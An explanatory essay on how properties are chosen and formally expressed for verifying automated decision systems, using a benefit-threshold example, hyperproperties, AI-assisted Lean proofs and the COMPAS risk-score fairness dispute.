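# Choosing and expressing properties for the formal verification of automated decision systems

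## What a verifier has to be told before it can prove anything

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system has a stated property for every input or run the model covers. Engineers have used it for decades on processor designs, device drivers and cryptographic code, where testing reaches only a tiny share of the possible cases. For example, nobody could test a program that adds two 64-bit numbers on all possible inputs, but one proof can show that it adds every pair correctly.

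An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, such as whether she receives a benefit, gets a loan or leaves jail before trial. Some of these systems follow rules that people wrote, and others use a model learned from past cases. Official definitions can be wider. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from rules-based systems to neural networks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give the deciding officer a score or recommendation.

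Before anyone can prove something about an automated decision system, someone has to choose the properties worth proving, and someone has to express them in a language that a verification tool accepts. Both tasks are harder for a system that makes decisions about people than for most of the software through which formal verification became known.

### System, environment, property

A verifier searches for a proof that a system has a given property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes three inputs to this task: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ. The verifier has to establish whether S satisfies Φ in E. In the paper's running example of a self-driving car, S models the car, E models the traffic around it, and Φ might be that the car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects.

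For a system that pays a benefit, S is the program and Φ is a property such as "nobody above the income limit receives money". E, the easiest of the three to forget, describes what can reach the program: the fields on the claim form, the values they may take, and the combinations that can occur. Engineers usually let E include more cases than occur in practice. This is safe, because a property that holds for every claimant E allows also holds for the real ones, but it produces false alarms. If E allows a three-year-old with twenty years of employment, the verifier may report a failure for that claimant. Excluding such records from E removes the false alarm, but the proof then assumes that none appears in the database.

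For a single piece of code, engineers often write these demands as a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what must be true before the code runs ("earnings are a whole number, zero or more"), and the postcondition is what the code then guarantees about the result. The guarantee does not apply if the precondition is false. If a clerk enters a year's earnings in the field for monthly earnings, the number may still satisfy the precondition, and the proof will still hold even though the result is based on the wrong figure.

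A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or no answer. A proof sometimes comes with a certificate that a separate program can check. A counterexample is an input or set of inputs on which the property fails. The verifier gives no answer when it runs out of time or memory, or when its method is too coarse to settle the question. A missing answer is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails. For rich enough systems, no algorithm can decide every case, so some will always go unanswered.

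*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the widely used testing library Hypothesis, separates four levels: the properties people want, the specification (the formal description of what the system should do), the implementation, and reality. Each step from one level to the next can go wrong. The talk argues that modelling the environment only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches the world. That is a fair warning about E, although the list of assumptions for a small rule-based program may be short enough for a person to read.

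### A benefit with a threshold

Suppose a benefit pays 300 a month to anyone who earns 1,000 or less. Write $e$ for monthly earnings, a whole number. The program computes

$$pay(e) = 300 \text{ if } e \le 1000, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

An official might want to ensure that nobody earning more than 1,000 gets the benefit. Formally, this threshold property says that for every $e$, if $e > 1000$ then $pay(e) = 0$. A verifier commonly checks such a property by searching for a counterexample, in this case an $e$ with $e > 1000$ and $pay(e) > 0$. The program has two branches. The branch that pays 300 requires $e \le 1000$, which contradicts $e > 1000$, and the other branch pays 0, which contradicts $pay(e) > 0$. No counterexample exists, so the property holds for every possible claimant.

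A claimant may care about something else, namely that her total income never falls when her earnings rise. Call this the no-loss property: for all earnings $a < b$,

$$a + pay(a) \le b + pay(b).$$

The verifier again searches for a violation, this time with a pair of values. If $a$ and $b$ are both at or below 1,000, both totals gain 300 and keep their order. If both are above 1,000, neither total changes. Since $a$ is the smaller number, the only remaining case has $a$ at or below 1,000 and $b$ above it, and the property is then violated whenever $a + 300 > b$. The verifier can return $a = 1000$ and $b = 1001$. Someone who earns 1,000 ends the month with 1,300, while someone who earns 1,001 ends it with 1,001 and would have to earn 1,300 to have as much.

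The program does what the rule requires, so the fault, if it is one, lies in the rule. A programmer cannot fix this, because any program that pays 300 at 1,000 and nothing at 1,001 breaks the no-loss property. Legislators could instead withdraw the benefit gradually, by 50 for every 100 earned above 1,000, until it reaches zero at 1,600. That rule satisfies the no-loss property but violates the threshold property, since a person earning 1,200 would receive 200. A verifier can expose the conflict between the agency's hard limit and the no-loss property the claimant wants, but people have to decide which to give up.

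The threshold property is also too weak on its own, because a program that pays nobody satisfies it. To rule that out, someone has to add the converse, that everyone who earns 1,000 or less receives 300. The threshold property protects the treasury, so a team that takes its requirements only from the treasury may omit the converse, which protects claimants. The team could then prove its program "correct" even if it leaves eligible people unpaid.

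Apart from the difficulty of choosing it, the no-loss property is hard to express because it involves two people. Many input languages, including those of many neural network verifiers, were originally developed for questions about one input at a time.

### The shapes a property can take

The threshold property is a single-run property, so an inspector can check it by looking at one claimant and one payment. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call this a trace property in *Hyperproperties*, where a trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. They treat a trace property as a set P of acceptable traces. If T is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system satisfies P when T ⊆ P, so each run passes or fails on its own.

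The no-loss property does not fit that definition. A claimant with 1,001 and no benefit is unobjectionable in isolation, and so is a claimant with 1,000 and a benefit of 300, but together they violate the property. A property that compares several runs of the same system is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider define it as a set H of acceptable *sets* of traces. A system satisfies it when the system's whole set of traces T is in H, so the runs are judged together. In one of their main examples, from computer security, the commands of users with a high clearance must not affect what users with a low clearance observe. The same property with a nationality field in place of the secret commands requires that two applications differing only in nationality receive the same decision, which many applicants would demand.

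Some hyperproperties can be refuted with a fixed number of runs, k. Clarkson and Schneider call these k-safety hyperproperties, and for the no-loss property k is two. A verifier can check such a property by combining k copies of the system into one larger system, which is in effect what the search over $a$ and $b$ did.

A rule often leaves details open for programmers to fill in. Any single-run property that the rule guarantees will also hold for a program that follows the rule, but a hyperproperty may not. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system free to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing. A program that always outputs the secret bit fits that description but reveals the secret. Similarly, suppose a regulation lets an office hold a claimant's interview on any day within a month. The permitted days are the same for every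 nationality, but software that always gives one nationality the last day obeys the regulation and still discriminates. A proof that the regulation treats nationalities equally would therefore not carry over to the code.

Other properties concern rates. An example is "fewer than 2 percent of people in the district earn between 1,001 and 1,299", the range in which a person would have more money by earning exactly 1,000. The program alone can't settle this, since the property may be true in one district and false in another that runs identical code. Group fairness requirements, such as equal approval rates for men and women, also depend on the population. To check such properties, a verifier needs a population model, which is an assumed probability distribution over the people the system will decide about.

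Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, builds this extra input into the statement of the problem. Traditional verification aims to prove E, M ⊨ P, which means that system M satisfies property P in environment E. For a learned model, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for both the data the developers have and the data the model will be used on later. A traditional proof covers *all* inputs, and Wing asks what "all" should range over here. Requiring the property to hold for every distribution would be too strict, since a hiring tool need not be fair to a population that could never exist, but one distribution is too few, because next year's applicants will differ from this year's. Wing suggests covering populations "similar" to the known one, and leaves open how to define similarity. Specifying unseen data also risks circularity, since the assumptions made about it may be the same ones used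 to build the model. To address this, Wing suggests testing D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description of D small enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

Finally, a property can concern the order or timing of events. For example, it might require that no payment stops before the claimant has had a warning letter, or that the office answers every claim within thirty days. Computer scientists divide such properties into safety, which forbids something bad, and liveness, which requires something good to happen eventually. "Every claim eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and no finite record can refute it, because the answer might still come later. The thirty-day limit is more useful to a claimant because a record can show that the office missed it. Engineers write these requirements in temporal logics, which are formal languages with operators for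 "always", "until" and "eventually". Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues point out in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* that the standard temporal logics refer to only one path of events at a time. Their extensions can refer to several, which is necessary to require that two people who file identical claims on the same day wait equally long.

### Why compilers are easier

A compiler translates a program from one language into another, and its main requirement fits in a sentence: the translated program must behave as the original did. Researchers have built and verified a compiler for most of the language C, but nobody has done the same for a web browser. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (July 2025), Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, explains why by separating tasks that are difficult from tasks that are "merely expensive". Verifying GCC, a huge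 compiler in everyday use, would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it. Verifying a browser is difficult because nobody can write down what the proof should prove.

Dodds lists five traits that useful specifications tend to share. They are mathematically clean, easy to reason about, and encapsulated, meaning that a clear boundary separates the system from its surroundings. Designers and users broadly agree on them. They are also stable, changing little when the system does. Compilers do well on all five, as do cryptographic libraries, where a published standard fixes the function that the code must compute, and a faster implementation does not change that function.

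The benefit program does well on the first two, at least in its toy form. It does badly on encapsulation, because the meaning of "earnings" depends on employers, tax offices and clerks, and because people may change how much they work once they know the limit. It does badly on agreement, because the official and the claimant want different things. It also does badly on stability, because a parliament can change the limit every year and a court can change what counts as income without any change to the code.

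Small systems can also be hard to specify, as Dodds shows with the PDF document format. PDF has a maintained standard and many implementations, and Galois spent several years on a formal specification. In a large collection of real files, most were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. People blame the PDF reader when a file will not open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each a little differently. The resulting specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor an agreed idea of what they should do. Organisations have similar trouble when they have too many informal specifications. Dodds describes clients who offer a two-slide deck or 7,000 pages of prose and, when the system contradicts it, reply that the point doesn't matter or that they changed it six months ago. A benefits agency has a statute, which has an authority that a slide deck lacks, but it also has regulations, staff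 manuals and the program itself, and these may not agree.

*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, is more optimistic about infrastructure. It estimates that 100 to 120 person-years would be enough to write eight to ten large specifications of things like processors, operating systems and databases. It also describes writing them as largely a social process among parties with different interests. That description fits decision systems even better, though the people a system refuses seldom take part in the process.

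### When proofs become cheap

In 2020, specifying and verifying properties of learned models both looked very difficult. Real models were too large for the tools, and some of their components had no convenient mathematical form. Researchers had made progress on pointwise robustness, the property that small changes to a given input don't change the output. For most other properties, engineers needed new work in each field just to state what they wanted, before they could try to verify it. Ordinary tools worked better on the conventional code around a model. An analysis of YOLO, a popular open-source vision program, found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero.

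Proof has since become much easier, at least for conventional software. The Galois essay argues that the difficulty of proof has held formal verification back until now, so specification has received less attention. It predicts that if AI makes proofs abundant, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel (the small core of an operating system) and then be stuck, because "even Claude can't tell us what to want".

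In early 2026, Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, converted the compression library zlib into Lean with minimal human guidance. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs, and a small trusted program checks each proof step. De Moura (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, at every compression level, for files under a gigabyte. The conversion took about a week and the proof runs to 32,000 lines, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026). The requirement fits on one line: decompress(compress(data)) = data.

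That line is a good specification by the standards of the Galois essay, but it leaves a lot out. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it and compress nothing. In April 2026 a researcher tested the Lean code with more than 105 million automatically generated runs and described the outcome in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, a remarkable result for a compression library. They did find a memory error in Lean's own runtime, on which every compiled Lean program relies, and a crash in the part that reads archive files. The crash is more instructive for decision systems because it occurred in code that nobody had written a theorem about, not because the prover failed.

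The forecast about compilers is also coming true. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists a 7,800-line correctness proof for the compiler CertiRocq among a year's fast results. Machine proof has advanced fastest in areas like this, where someone had already written down what to prove. Mathematics is another such area, since its famous conjectures are already stated. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented a broad range of new results in a single release, along with proofs in Lean.

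De Moura is hopeful about the remaining step, because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one, and a failed proof attempt reveals hidden assumptions. Both points apply to the benefit program, within limits. A plain transcription of the rule could serve as the specification, and a verifier could show that the agency's large production system agrees with it for every claimant. But that proof would succeed even if total income still dropped by 299 at the threshold. A proof attempt tests the assumptions behind a property that someone has stated, and nobody has to state the no-loss property to finish this proof. De Moura also asks who decides what "correct" means, and argues that a public formal specification at least makes the answer open to audit.

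### How far the hopeful programme reaches

Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2017 that specifying a learned component is hard, and perhaps even impossible, when its task resembles a Turing test, as recognising a pedestrian does. They advised engineers to specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system instead, such as a car's distance from other objects, and leave the image recogniser without a complete definition of "pedestrian". They added that tools could infer likely specifications from observed behaviour, and that a system should monitor, while it runs, the assumptions about the environment on which its proof depends.

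The advice about end-to-end behaviour is sound for expressing properties of decision systems. The no-loss property is itself end-to-end, and it means the same thing whether the program contains two branches or a neural network. A lender has an easier task than a carmaker in one respect, because income and debt are named quantities on a form, while a pedestrian is a pattern of pixels. Monitoring is also useful, because a program can send a claim to a human when the figures fall outside the range assumed in the proof.

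The advice helps much less with choosing properties. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should not hit people, so an engineer who moves up to the level of the whole system finds a requirement that is already settled. With a benefit or a loan, the behaviour of the whole system is the decision itself, which people disagree about. Inferring a specification from past behaviour could make matters worse, since a tool that learns what "correct" means from an agency's old decisions will also treat the agency's unlawful refusals as correct.

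The Galois essay is closer to this programme than it first appears. Dodds doubts that most systems have a complete specification, and recommends partial ones, which are useful immediately, as test cases are. Partial properties are enough for much of what affected people want. Proving that income never falls when earnings rise doesn't require a full account of a benefit system, just as the Rust compiler can rule out memory errors in a program without any account of what the program is for.

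Wing observes that some desired properties of AI systems, including transparency and ethics, "have yet to be formalized or may not be formalizable", and that only properties people manage to formalize can be verified. A single request can combine a property that can be formalized with one that may not be. For example, a refused claimant wants a letter that explains the decision. A verifier could prove that every refusal letter names the rule that the program applied and the figure that triggered it, but she and other readers like her would have to judge whether the letter is understandable.

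## COMPAS risk scores: people disagree about what should be proved

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe (later equivant) developed it, and some US courts have consulted its scores when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. In 2016 journalists and Northpointe analysed the same records from one Florida county and reached opposite conclusions about whether the scores were biased against Black defendants. They disagreed mainly about which property an unbiased score should have.

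### The scores and the 2016 dispute

In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire. COMPAS then gave each defendant at least three scores, for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Each score ran from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. A judge still made the decision, so COMPAS counts as an automated decision system only in the wider sense, which includes software that advises an official.

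Outsiders could not inspect the formula. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the scores came from 137 questions and that the company kept the calculation secret but named education and employment among the factors. The company, equivant, later objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

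ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the journalists' method. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. A person counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count. For their best-known comparison the journalists had 7,214 people with two years of records, and they merged the medium and high labels into one, "higher risk". The counts for Black and white defendants were:

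| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had the higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants had the low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that the software erred against Black defendants and in favour of white ones.

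Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It compares how often defendants with the same label reoffended, instead of how often defendants with the same outcome were labeled higher-risk. ProPublica's own table supports Northpointe on this point. Among defendants with a higher-risk label, 63 percent of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent of white defendants (505 of 854) reoffended, so the label indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

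### Two properties, written out

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives both demands an exact form. Write $R$ for a defendant's group (b or w), $S$ for the score, and $s$ for the cut-off above which the label is "higher risk", here 4. Let $Y = 1$ if the person reoffends and $Y = 0$ if not. The journalists' property, *error rate balance*, has two parts:

$$P(S > s \mid Y = 0, R = b) = P(S > s \mid Y = 0, R = w)$$

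$$P(S \le s \mid Y = 1, R = b) = P(S \le s \mid Y = 1, R = w)$$

The top line requires equal false positive rates (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders who get the higher-risk label. The bottom line requires equal false negative rates (FNR), the share of reoffenders who get the low-risk label. The company's property, *predictive parity*, is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S > s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 \mid S > s, R = w).$$

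Each side of this equation is a positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with the higher-risk label who go on to reoffend.

Both properties are forms of group fairness. A defendant who will not reoffend wants her chance of being wrongly labelled high risk to be no higher for her group than for another. The judge can't know who will reoffend and has only the label to go on, so she wants it to indicate the same chance of reoffending whichever group the defendant belongs to.

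Another group definition, *calibration*, requires predictive parity at every single score, so that a 7 means the same chance of reoffending in both groups. A team of academics who criticised the journalists' analysis found that COMPAS was calibrated. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a cut-off, because one group's scores may bunch just above the cut-off while the other's spread up to 10. *Statistical parity* requires that an equal share of each group get the higher-risk label, regardless of what its members go on to do. COMPAS was far from meeting this requirement, since 59 percent of Black defendants in the table had the label, against 35 percent of white defendants. Chouldechova considers statistical parity suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

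### Why the two properties conflict

Take a group of $N$ people, of whom a share $p$ reoffend. The number who reoffend and have the higher-risk label is $pN(1 - FNR)$. By the definition of PPV, for each correct higher-risk label there are $(1 - PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones, so the number of wrong labels is

$$pN(1 - FNR) \times \frac{1 - PPV}{PPV}.$$

Those wrong labels all fall on the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

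$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1 - PPV}{PPV} \times (1 - FNR).$$

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the score correctly labels 300 of them higher-risk. Since 60 percent of the higher-risk labels are correct, there must be 500 of them, of which 200 are wrong. The group has 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 percent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend, and the score correctly labels 180 of them higher-risk. It gives 300 such labels in total, so 120 are wrong. The second group has 700 people who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 17 percent. The PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled higher-risk in the first group.

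The conflict disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate, or if the score makes no mistakes. Neither was true in Broward County. Chouldechova finds reoffending rates of 51 percent for Black and 39 percent for white defendants in the journalists' data, so a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates. Those percentages may be inaccurate, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how the journalists built their two-year datasets. The equation holds for any reoffending rates, but the size of the gap it implies between the groups' error rates depends on the true ones.

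An agency that wants to shrink the gap has to accept either more false negatives among Black defendants or unequal predictive values. If it kept predictive values equal and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, Chouldechova calculates that the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28 percent to around 70 percent, so the score would miss most of those who reoffend. If it instead let predictive values differ and gave Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants, the figures in the table imply that 70 percent of Black defendants with the higher-risk label would reoffend, against 59 percent of white defendants with it. The agency could do this by setting a separate cut-off for each race, which Chouldechova regards as acceptable in some cases. But then two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their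 race, which many people would also call discrimination.

Unequal error rates do harm only through the decisions based on the scores. Chouldechova calculates the effect of a simple policy in which everyone with the higher-risk label gets a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who do not reoffend would spend about six more days there on average than white ones, based on the Broward figures. If the label brought extra help instead, the same gap would favour Black defendants. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support, so an agency needs to know what the score is for before it can choose between the properties.

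### What a verifier can settle

A verifier could check either property, given the scoring formula, the cut-off and a population model. The population model needs an assumption about who reoffends, which the software never computes, and a proof would depend heavily on that assumption. Checking either property on past records requires only counting, not a proof, and counting is all the journalists could do without the formula.

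A verifier could also detect the conflict before anyone builds a score. If an agency's draft specification required equal error rates and equal predictive values, a solver could use the two reoffending rates and the equation above to show that no imperfect score meets both requirements. That would save the agency from paying for an impossible system. As with the benefit threshold, people would still have to decide which requirement to drop, because fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

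Someone also has to choose a tolerance, because rates in real data are almost never exactly equal. The predictive values of 63 and 59 percent differ by nearly four points, so COMPAS would pass a test that allowed a gap of five points and fail one that allowed three. The tolerance also affects the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates, because allowing even a small difference in predictive values considerably widens the range of possible error rates. A vendor that sets its own tolerance when proving "predictive parity" is therefore making a policy decision, even though it looks like a technical one.

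Both properties also use arrest as a proxy for crime. In the statistics that Chouldechova cites, police in the United States solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so some people recorded as law-abiding did reoffend. If police catch one group's offenders more often than another's, a score could satisfy either property in the arrest data but violate it for actual reoffending.

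### What people say about the questions COMPAS asks

The dispute of 2016 was about outcomes. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked members of the public about something else, namely which facts a bail program should use. Their main survey had 576 respondents in the United States: 196 experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and 380 people from a panel chosen to resemble the census. Respondents read that judges in Broward County had started using a computer program to help with bail decisions. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. The Mechanical Turk workers answered as follows, with neutral answers left out:

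| Information | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
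| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The census-like panel ranked the items similarly but agreed less. In the table, respondents were nearly unanimous on only the top two items, and a majority rejected five of the ten. None of the ten is race or sex, so checking for direct use of those attributes would not have flagged any of them.

To find out why people object, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties that a piece of information might have. Respondents rated whether it can be assessed reliably, whether it is relevant to the decision, whether it is private, and whether a person can change it by choice. They also rated whether it can cause the person to breach bail, whether it can result from belonging to a group protected by law, whether using it can harm such groups, and whether using it can start a vicious cycle. For example, if having friends with a record leads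 to longer detention, more people have a record, and their friends' scores rise in turn.

A single statistical model then used these ratings to predict whether a respondent would call an item fair, with about 88 percent accuracy for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87 percent for the panel. Relevance had the largest effect, while the two properties connected with discrimination had no statistically significant effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people judge fairness from the properties in much the same way, but disagree mostly about the properties themselves, especially about what causes what. They therefore hope that better causal data could bring people closer to agreement.

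That hope may be too strong. Calling information "relevant for making this decision" is already close to calling its use fair, so it is not surprising that one rating predicts the other. Someone who dislikes judging a man by his school grades may call the grades irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness had little effect on people's other ratings, but respondents can have a moral reaction to a question even when nobody asks them about fairness. The survey also described the program as using all ten kinds of information, while the company says that most of the questionnaire is not used in the risk score.

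For verification, the survey is still more useful than the dispute over rates. "The score does not depend on the arrests of a defendant's friends" is a precise property. It requires that two questionnaires that differ only in the answer about friends' arrests receive the same score. Like the nationality requirement on a benefit program, it compares two runs and needs no population model. A defendant could understand what had been proved, although the proof would not cover indirect routes, since the answer about neighbourhood crime may carry some of the same information.

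### What people will trade away

A system's designers often cannot improve one quality without damaging another. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues asked 777 people in the United States which of these losses they would accept (*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, September 2026). Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which software estimated the risk that a prisoner would reoffend, that a mortgage borrower would default, that a job applicant would be a bad fit, or that an insurance customer would develop heart disease. The estimate affected the prisoner's sentence, the borrower's interest rate, the applicant's chance of being hired or the customer's premium.

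Participants first rated how acceptable it was for an employee or an automated system to make the assessment. In the prison scenario, 46 percent found the human acceptable and 33 percent the software. The gap was wider for mortgages (73 against 46 percent) and hiring (76 against 44 percent), but almost absent for insurance. Participants who preferred humans wrote that a person can notice circumstances that the data omit. Many of them also worried about prejudice and bad moods in human assessors, and valued software for its consistency. In the prison scenario, members of minority groups were less accepting of automation than other participants.

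Participants then chose between graded options. When choosing between fairness and accuracy, 68 to 80 percent picked options that favoured accuracy, with the highest share in the prison scenario. When choosing between fairness and the privacy of people in the training data, their preferences depended on the scenario. One such question described a risk that an employee could find out whether a particular person's sensitive data had been used to train the system. On that question, 63 percent put fairness first in the prison scenario and 76 percent did so in the hiring scenario, but 60 percent put privacy first in the mortgage scenario.

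The 80 percent does not show public support for accurate but racially biased sentencing. Bosri and colleagues described bias as favouring brunettes, to avoid stirring up existing loyalties. A participant who accepted "strong" bias accepted that brunettes got lenient treatment while everybody else got a correct result. The other end of the scale was a system with no favourites and highly incorrect results. Several participants said they chose accuracy because a wrong sentence is unfair, so for them the researchers' two categories overlapped. Bosri and colleagues also warn that people judged favouring one group less harshly than marginalising another, although the two can have the same effect.

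The two surveys give an agency some guidance about which inputs to exclude and a reason not to copy priorities from one field to another. Neither included a choice between equal error rates and equal predictive values, and neither specifically recruited people whom a score had affected. Bosri and colleagues call their participants "experiential experts" but did not know which of the four kinds of decision any of them had faced.

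### Objections to the process, and to having the system at all

Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that formulas like those above define a score's fairness only in terms of its inputs and outputs, while people care about how a decision was made. A proof about the scores would also not cover what judges decide after seeing them. Movva cites a study from Kentucky in which judges did not always use the risk scores, and used them in different ways when they did.

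Some demands about process, such as the rule about friends' arrests, can be stated precisely. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* adds the demand that decisions not be arbitrary, in two senses. A decision can be arbitrary because the office applies its rules inconsistently, and a verifier can help with this by proving that the program follows the written rule in every case. It can also be arbitrary because the rule has no good reason behind it. The chapter's example is a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes, and a program that did this could still be proved to follow its rule in every case.

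Only part of the right to contest a decision can be expressed as a formal property. An agency could require that every detained defendant receive the answers used to calculate her score, that the software recalculate the score whenever a court corrects a record, and that a second person review each objection within two days. Temporal logic can express these properties of the office's workflow, but a verifier cannot check whether the reviewer seriously considers the objection.

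A person contesting a decision may also need to raise a fact that the form has no field for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes how an assessor used an automated system to decide on home care for a person with disabilities. One field asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. Even if the software processed that form exactly as specified, the person needed someone with the authority to override the result.

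The chapter also raises the question of legitimacy, which it defines as whether it is morally justifiable to use automated methods at all in a given situation. It argues that this question should come before any comparison between groups, because debating fair distribution within an unjust institution may help to sustain it. It also observes that many firms can fairly easily equalise decisions across groups without answering objections to the system itself. Movva takes this position on pretrial risk scores, arguing that arrest data reflect how police treat different communities as much as how individuals behave, and that data scientists would do better to study the justice system than to score defendants.

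Proving a property of COMPAS could not address that objection, because the objection is not about how COMPAS behaves. A proof could weaken the objectors' position if an agency presents "verified fair" as a reason to buy the product. But the objection does not settle the matter by itself, because judges without scores also make biased decisions, and Chouldechova points to a large literature in which statistical instruments tend to predict more accurately than professionals do. A county that abandons the score still has to decide whom to release, and people can also question whether that process is fair.

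### Methods for deriving properties

Winikoff (2019), in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, proposes a procedure for finding properties when a team has none ready-made. It starts from a general principle in plain English, such as "do no harm". The designer takes the opposite, "harm", and asks how the system could cause it. Using knowledge of the field and a diagram of the system's goals, she breaks each answer down until every part is specific enough to write in logic. She then negates these parts to get the properties to verify.

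Winikoff's example is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. "Harm" splits into failing to keep the person healthy and failing to keep her safe. Poor health splits into too little food, too little drink and the wrong medication. One of the resulting properties is

$$\Box(\text{leave} \to (\text{follow} \lor \text{inform})),$$

where $\Box$ means "always": whenever the person leaves the house, the robot follows her or informs someone. At each step the designer also asks whether ruling out all the listed failures would rule out the original harm. In the example the answer is no, because health also requires exercise and company, so the designer has to add branches.

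For pretrial release, the procedure could begin with "nobody stays in jail without need". Scoring a defendant on another person's record could violate this. The danger is realistic, since nearly 4 percent of a sample of 400 matches were wrong when ProPublica matched scores to court records by name and date of birth. A designer could then derive the property that no score takes effect until someone has confirmed the defendant's identity by fingerprint. A verifier could check this property, which neither side of the 2016 dispute asked for.

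Another branch would be "the software labels someone higher risk who would not have reoffended". The procedure cannot go further here, because nobody can tell whether a particular person would have reoffended. The property has to be about rates instead, but linear temporal logic, the language Winikoff chose, has no probabilities. Winikoff allows for richer logics and lists probability as future work. The care-robot example already has this gap, since it assumes that a person who gets a reminder to eat will eat, so the proof would cover the reminders but not whether the person eats.

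Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, concentrate on discrimination. They cite a requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background", which no one could verify. A usable requirement, they argue, has to name the people it protects, the characteristics that should not count, the information that may count even if it disadvantages a protected group, and the definition of fairness that applies. Blindness, for example, may count when an authority decides who can take a driving test. They plan a knowledge graph, a database of linked concepts, to help engineers fill in these details. A tool called FairReq would help engineers write the requirements, and FairCheck would check designs and code against them.

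This was a plan in September 2025 and had no results to judge. Its checklist would still have been useful in Broward County. The entry for people would have been defendants awaiting trial, the characteristic would have been race, and the permitted information could plausibly have included prior convictions. The last entry, the definition of fairness, would have been blank, and whoever filled it in would have had to choose between error rates and predictive values before the county used any scores. The planned graph could list both definitions and note that they conflict. Its content would come from research literature and law, which contain arguments for each definition.

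The checklist does not obviously cover most of what respondents told Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. They objected to questions about school grades and social life mainly because the answers seemed irrelevant, and irrelevance is not a form of discrimination. Winikoff's procedure could handle that complaint if somebody raised it, but it is meant for a human designer, who decides when the list of harms is complete. Winikoff does not settle whether anyone else can use the procedure successfully, or how to handle conflicts between goals, as when the person asks the robot to stop reminding her to drink.

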